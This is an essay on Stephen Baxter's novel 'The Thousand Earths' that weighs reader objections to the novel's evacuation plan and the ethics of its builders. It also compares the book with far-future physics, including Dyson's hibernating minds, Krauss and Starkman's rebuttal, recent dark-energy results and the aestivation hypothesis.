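The builders therefore needed something better than tradition, and they had a machine. Much of it still works. The Substrate runs continuously without anyone's help, so the light comes on every morning and people do not float away. But the evacuation system has to lie idle for ages and then work at once, among people who may not want it to, and an empire can apparently stop it by removing a few Avatars.

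They also had Hackett, who accepted a commission to travel among the discs and monitor the experiment. His memory has an advantage over both machinery and religion because he heard the plan explained himself. But he is nearly always away. If he made a hundred inspections in the rest of his life, spread evenly over a hundred trillion years, they would be a trillion years apart, and 100,000 generations of discs would pass between visits.

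One Goodreads reader complains that Hackett has forgotten his niece by the end, though he set out so that somebody would remember her. Another thinks he achieves nothing in all that time except accidentally helping a tyrannical empire take over a world.

Religion is the most durable of the three. It needs no fuel and no visitor, and killing one believer leaves many others to carry it on. But people pass it on by retelling it, and each teller keeps what matters to the living. For most of ten million years nobody needed directions to the exit, so tellers had little reason to keep them.

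### Why does nobody leave?

Readers have repeatedly asked why Mela's people, with 999 other worlds in plain view, never try to reach one. Yon wonders why they don't develop spacecraft, but acknowledges that they may lack the time or resources, or may be ignoring the inevitable. Clare O'Beara, on Goodreads, finds it unbelievable that nobody even asks.

Her objection is stronger than Yon's, because building a spacecraft would have been close to impossible. Mela's society has telescopes, plants that provide transparent wood for windows, and crops that grow as ready meals, but it moves goods by horse-drawn cart and towed barge. A manufactured world would contain no coal or oil unless the builders had put them there.

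The distances are also large. If the Earths on the far side of the sphere look like dots to the naked eye, they must be at least four and a half million kilometres away. If a thousand discs are spaced evenly over a sphere of that size, each is at least 250,000 kilometres from its nearest neighbour, about two thirds of the distance to the Moon. Thirty years is a short time for a country that uses barges to develop spaceflight over that distance, especially when it is losing half its land in the first nine years.

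This does not explain why nobody thinks of it. People who expect to die will try things that cannot work, and a signal would be much easier than a voyage. Mela learned at school that telescopes show detail on the more distant Earths. An astronomer on one of them could presumably watch her world shrink, and might notice a pattern of large fires on its night side.

The silence of the other 999 worlds is also puzzling, and Lunan takes it as a sign that the whole plan is in serious trouble. The most likely explanation is that they are in the same condition as Mela's world, with no Avatars and nothing faster than a horse. The builders relied on each disc's neighbours to rescue it, but they gave all thousand worlds the same kind of people and the same kind of start, so whatever made one world forget the plan could easily make the rest forget it too.

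### Is it right to "farm people"?

O'Beara also asks whether it is right to "farm people" so that vast numbers of humans can exist over a long period. The builders could reasonably answer that nobody consents to being born and every world ends. A disc is habitable for ten million years, about fifty times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed. If its population stays roughly level, only about one in 100,000 of the people who ever live there will be alive during the last thirty years. The others live ordinary lives under a sky full of blue worlds. Even Mela could not have had a better life on a safer planet, because she would not have existed without the discs.

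This answer would excuse almost any treatment of people whose lives were still worth living. Parents cannot ask a child's permission before having it either, but they still owe the child food. The builders knew to within a small margin when each disc would fail. They took on a duty to evacuate the last generation when they put people on the disc, and they left that duty to a service that nobody would test for thousands of years at a time.

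Real plans for long space voyages raise a milder form of the question. Christopher Mason, in *Could a Self-Sustaining Starship Carry Humanity to Distant Worlds?*, writes of crews "born into a mission that, by definition, they could not choose". Project Hyperion, a design competition for a crewed starship, assumes a voyage of 250 years, or about ten generations. The generations in the middle would see neither the departure nor the arrival, but they would at least know they were on a ship and where it was going.

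Mela's people do not know why their world was built, and this counts against the plan even on its builders' terms. The builders meant the discs to give humanity time to think about what to do after the stars are gone. A hundred trillion years is ample time, but the people living through it cannot work on a question that nobody has told them about.

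## How long thought can last after the stars

The builders of the Thousand Earths gave humanity a hundred trillion years to decide what to do when the stars are gone. Baxter chose the figure well. In *A Dying Universe* (1997), Adams and Laughlin used known physics to calculate that galaxies will run out of gas for new stars between one trillion and a hundred trillion years from now. The smallest red dwarfs will burn out at about the same time.

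The discs, however, run on Substrate rather than starlight, and they need very little fuel. An Earth's mass of it, converted completely into energy, would keep a thousand discs lit for nearly fifty quadrillion years, about five hundred times as long as the builders planned. The builders had reason to worry about the end of the stars, but they need not have stopped there for lack of fuel.

### What is left to burn

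After the last ordinary stars burn out, the galaxy consists mainly of white dwarfs, which are the cooling cores of dead stars, and brown dwarfs, which are balls of gas too light to burn hydrogen. Adams and Laughlin estimate that about once in a hundred billion years, two brown dwarfs collide and merge into an object heavy enough to ignite. Each resulting star burns for some 25 trillion years, so about a hundred are alight at any one time.

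| Energy source | Until about | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Colliding brown dwarfs | 10²³ years | About a hundred dim stars in a galaxy |
| Dark matter annihilating inside white dwarfs | 10²⁵ years, but only 10¹⁹ for stars that escape the galaxy | White dwarfs with surfaces at 63 K, near the freezing point of nitrogen |
| Decay of protons | 10³⁷ years | A faint warmth as white dwarfs dissolve |
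| Evaporation of black holes | 10¹⁰⁰ years | Very weak radiation, with a burst at the end |

This is partly speculative, because dark matter may not consist of particles that annihilate one another, and nobody has seen a proton decay. If the estimate for white dwarfs is right, though, each one gives off about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ watts, and a whole galaxy of them shines about as brightly as the Sun. Lighting a disc of the size suggested for Mela's would take about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ watts, so the builders could light a thousand discs if they could collect and convert all the heat of 220 white dwarfs.

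### Dyson's slow, cold minds

In *Time without end*, the physicist Freeman Dyson (1979) asked whether a finite store of energy could support an infinite amount of thought. He first considered what a mind is. If consciousness needs flesh, it needs warmth and liquid water, and it must end when the fuel runs out. If it depends only on structure, it could move into a computer or even a cloud of charged dust, and could then choose its own temperature. Dyson called himself a philosophical optimist and assumed the second.

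He then supposed that if somebody copied a living creature into a form that ran at half the temperature, the copy would live at half the speed and notice no difference. The rate of thought is therefore proportional to the temperature *T*. The energy each thought uses is also proportional to *T*, because a thought produces a fixed amount of entropy, or disorder, and getting rid of entropy takes less energy in the cold. Multiplying the two gives the power a mind consumes:

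*P* ∝ *QT*²,

where *Q* measures the mind's complexity. A human being gives off about 200 watts at 300 K and has, by Dyson's reckoning, a moment of consciousness about once a second. A copy at 3 K would use 0.02 watts and have one every hundred seconds.

A society could therefore stretch its energy by cooling down as it aged, but waste heat would limit how far it could cool. The most heat that a given amount of matter can radiate at low temperatures falls as *T*³, faster than the power the society uses, so below a certain temperature it would produce heat faster than it could shed it. The society would have to stay above that temperature, using energy at a steady rate until none was left.

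Dyson's way round this was hibernation. A sleeping society stops producing heat but its radiators go on working. Suppose it stays awake for a fraction of the time proportional to *T*. Its average power then falls as *T*³, in step with what it can radiate, and its average rate of thought falls as *T*². Over all future time,

total energy ∝ ∫ *T*³ d*t*, and total thought ∝ ∫ *T*² d*t*.

If the society lets its temperature fall as *t*^(−*p*), the first integral is finite when *p* is greater than 1/3, and the second grows without limit when *p* is 1/2 or less. Any value of *p* between 1/3 and 1/2 therefore allows endless thought on a finite amount of energy.

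Dyson's own example uses *p* = 3/8. A society that started today at 300 K would cool to about 11 K by the time the stars went out. It would then be awake for roughly one day in 28, and because it would also think more slowly, it would need nearly 800 years to have a year's worth of experience. By then it would have used two thirds of the energy it would ever use, and the remaining third would last for ever. Dyson estimated that a society as complex as humanity in 1979 would use, in total, about as much energy as the Sun radiates in eight hours.

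He also thought immortality "hardly worthwhile" if his immortals had to erase their origins to make room for new experience. A digital memory has limited capacity because a society has a finite number of atoms to build it from. He suggested storing information instead in a quantity that can be measured ever more finely, such as the angle between two stars as they move apart. The capacity of such a memory grows with the logarithm of time, extremely slowly but without end.

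### Krauss and Starkman's reply

Dyson wrote nearly twenty years before astronomers discovered that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000), Krauss and Starkman examined how this affects his argument if dark energy is a cosmological constant, an energy of empty space whose density stays the same as space expands.

The accelerating expansion of the universe puts most of its energy out of reach. Everything beyond our own supercluster of galaxies recedes so quickly that its light stretches by a factor of 5,000 every 150 billion years. After a trillion years, light that was originally visible would have a wavelength of more than 200 light-years. The novel is accurate on this point, since Hackett wakes at about that date and finds that the other galaxies have vanished.

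Accelerating expansion also sets a minimum temperature. A universe with a cosmological constant has a horizon beyond which nothing can reach us, and this horizon gives off extremely faint radiation at a fixed temperature. Any radiator eventually reaches that temperature, and cooling a mind further takes more energy than it saves. Each thought therefore requires a minimum amount of energy, so a civilisation with a finite store of energy can have only a finite number of thoughts.

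Krauss and Starkman went on to argue that thought must end in any universe that expands for ever, even one without a cosmological constant. They calculated that a civilisation in any such universe can collect only a finite amount of energy, because matter and radiation thin out faster than machines can gather them. Dyson had already assumed a finite supply, so this does not weaken his argument, but two of their other objections do.

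One problem is that a hibernating society needs an alarm clock to wake it, and the clock uses energy while everybody sleeps. Any clock made from a finite number of particles will also fail eventually, with nobody awake to repair it. Spare clocks, or sleepers who woke in shifts, could postpone the failure for a very long time, but not for ever.

Krauss and Starkman's objection about memory is harder to answer. A finite system has a finite number of possible states, so a mind that never erased anything would eventually have had every thought it could have. To go on having experiences, it must erase information, which uses energy. A mind could perhaps avoid this by repeating the same states. Krauss and Starkman allowed that this might be "nirvana" but did not consider it life. Dyson's measurement of angles does not obviously help, because a finite instrument cannot record ever finer differences,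 and in an accelerating universe the more distant stars disappear.

The dispute is about whether thought can last forever, so it doesn't undermine the builders' plan, which covers only a hundred trillion (10¹⁴) years. Krauss and Starkman themselves say that creatures with metabolisms like ours could in principle find enough energy for more than 10⁵⁰ years.

### Is dark energy constant?

The lowest temperature exists only if dark energy stays constant, which recent measurements have put in doubt. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) maps galaxies to trace how the universe has expanded. Its March 2025 results covered nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars, and strengthened the case that dark energy is weakening. According to Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026), the signal appeared only when researchers combined the map with other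 measurements, and a 2026 result has since shifted part of the evidence back towards constant dark energy. If the weakening is real, it began about 4.5 billion years ago. Space Daily's *We tend to think dark energy has always pushed the universe outward* (2026) reports that the evidence was still short of what physicists call a discovery.

Later results have mostly sustained the doubt. A catalogue of almost 3,000 exploding white dwarfs, reported in September, also suggests that dark energy changes over time (Lea 2026, *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*). Two months later the Dark Energy Survey, a separate project, published final results that do not quite fit the leading theory (Quanta Magazine 2026, *What Makes Up the Cosmos?*). Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, told Schilling (2026, *Dark energy could be fading*) that she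 was "very convinced" the universe may be expanding differently than expected.

Weakening dark energy would help Dyson's scheme only if the expansion stopped accelerating. According to Krauss and Starkman's equations, that requires the density of the dominant energy in the universe to fall at least as fast as the inverse square of the universe's size. There would then be no minimum temperature, and hibernation would become possible again, though the problems of the clock and the memory would remain.

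Schilling also mentions a remote possibility that expansion will reverse and the universe will collapse. Dyson had found that minds in a collapsing universe could think faster as it heated up, but never fast enough to fit endless thought into the time left. In his simple model, the universe lasts about a hundred billion years in all, so it would have ended long before anybody built the Thousand Earths.

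### What warm people cost

If thought is what matters, the builders were astonishingly wasteful. Landauer's limit, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, gives the least energy that a computer must release as heat to erase one bit of information:

*E* = *kT* ln 2,

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. This comes to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K, roughly the temperature of a human body, and 3 × 10⁻²³ joules at 3 K. The same energy therefore pays for a hundred times as many erasures in the cold. Dyson's figure for human complexity is closely related, since 200 joules at 300 K would pay for about 7 × 10²² erasures. A brain does not erase anything like that many bits in a second, and much of the energy goes on keeping the body alive, but the hundredfold saving applies to the whole amount if Dyson's scaling holds.

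If ten million people live on a disc the size of Mela's, it needs about 33 million watts of daylight per person, some 160,000 times what their bodies use. Cold minds do not need daylight or farmland. Leaving out the daylight and cooling the minds to 3 K would together cut the energy needed for each thought by a factor of about 16 million.

The fuel in a single disc, which keeps ten million people alive for ten million years, could then give the same number of cold minds about 160 trillion years of experience each. That is more than the builders hoped to get from ten billion discs. The minds would run at a hundredth of our speed, so that much experience would take 16 quadrillion years. Radiators at 3 K could shed the waste heat from all ten million minds while covering only about three per cent of the disc's area. These figures leave out the resources the machinery would need and assume that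 a copied mind is conscious.

People in the novel seem to have accepted that assumption long before. By Hackett's second return, most of humanity lived without bodies in the Substrate. The physicist Frank Wilczek expects advanced artificial minds to prefer cold, dark places and to stay small so that signals can cross them quickly (Centauri Dreams, *Computation Between the Stars*, 2018). Baxter's builders might have been able to live that way, but they chose to make farmland.

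### Should they have waited for the cold?

Some theorists have argued that a sensible civilisation would do little until the universe was colder. The radiation left over from the Big Bang is now at about 3 K and cools exponentially as space expands. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, calculated that it will reach its lowest temperature, about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K, in 1.4 trillion years. By Landauer's limit, a joule could then erase 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today. The mass of the Earth, converted to energy then, could power more computation than the observable universe could now.

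They offered this as a solution to the Fermi paradox. Older civilisations may have claimed their territory and gone to sleep until conditions improve, which they called aestivation, after the way some animals sleep through a hot season. They admitted that the full gain is impractical. Near the lowest temperature, a civilisation the size of a supercluster would need about 10¹⁷ years to get rid of the heat from erasing one bit. A more realistic target is a hundred-millionth of a degree above absolute zero, which the background will reach in about 270 billion years. Each joule would still allow about 300 million times as much computation as it does today.

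Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, objected that the calculation assumes a computer must dump its entropy into the background radiation, when the present universe has many other places to put it. If a civilisation has a hot object and a cold one, it can run an engine between them, use the work to erase bits, and put the entropy into the cold object until the two reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase depends on how far the objects were from equilibrium to begin with, not on the temperature of the background radiation.

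By this argument, a civilisation can start thinking at once without giving up the later bonus. Waiting helps only after it has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up every temperature difference within it. From then on, if it waits for the end, it can erase a number of bits inversely proportional to the final temperature, but it gains almost nothing if it exploits each small drop in the background temperature as it happens.

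The objection seriously weakens aestivation as an explanation for why we see no sign of other civilisations. Civilisations that wanted to compute as much as possible would be seizing matter now, and we might expect to notice. Even if the objection is right, a cold universe would still be valuable to any civilisation that had used up the alternatives.

The Thousand Earths look wasteful on either view. The builders start work after about a trillion years, when the cosmic background has almost finished cooling, and use their energy to make daylight that ends up as warm radiation in space. Sandberg and colleagues assume that nearly every goal benefits from more computation. Keeping unmodified humans alive is an exception, because they would die at 3 K. The builders seem to have wanted to keep people alive, and their use of energy would be wasteful only if they had instead wanted as much thought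 as possible.

### Baxter's other endings

Baxter had written about the colder alternative more than twenty years earlier. *Manifold: Time* (1999) begins at the end of the universe, when matter has decayed and the last descendants of humanity survive in a computing medium that loses no energy. They can live for ever but will never learn anything new, and will eventually run out of thoughts. This is very close to the existence that Krauss and Starkman refused to call life. Some of the descendants find it unbearable and reach back to the early 21st century to change history. A review on the personal website Fourmilab says the novel makes intelligence "a central player in the unfolding of the cosmos" and suggests that our descendants may become engineers of the universe's fate.

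SF Encyclopedia says Baxter's "standard conclusion to a story of any heft" is transcendence, a paradise of bodiless intelligence that humans may hope to join. *The Thousand Earths* puts something like this in the middle of the story. Humanity has a vast network of minds after five billion years, and a trillion years later the builders return to farms, boats and quarrelling families.

One advantage of writing about ordinary people is that they have something to lose. A mind that can slow down or sleep through a trillion bad years has little reason to care about the next thirty years. Mela will be forty-two when her world ends, so she has to decide whom to save and where to go. Concrete losses also make the physics of the far future easier to care about, because anybody can understand a house with half its rooms missing.

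Ordinary people also avoid the boredom of *Manifold: Time*. Mela's world never runs out of new experience because its people die and their children start again knowing almost nothing. Krauss and Starkman argued that a finite mind must erase old memories to go on living, and in a society of mortals this happens automatically. But Mela's people have lost nearly all trace of their origins, including the instructions for leaving, and this is the kind of loss Dyson most wanted to avoid.

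The choice also lets Baxter avoid the hardest question, which is what to do when the stars are gone. None of the reviewers reports anyone deciding this, and Mela's story is about surviving until then. If Adams and Laughlin are right about white dwarfs, her people could last longer without becoming cold machines, because a few hundred white dwarfs could light a thousand warm worlds for about a hundred thousand times as long as the builders planned.
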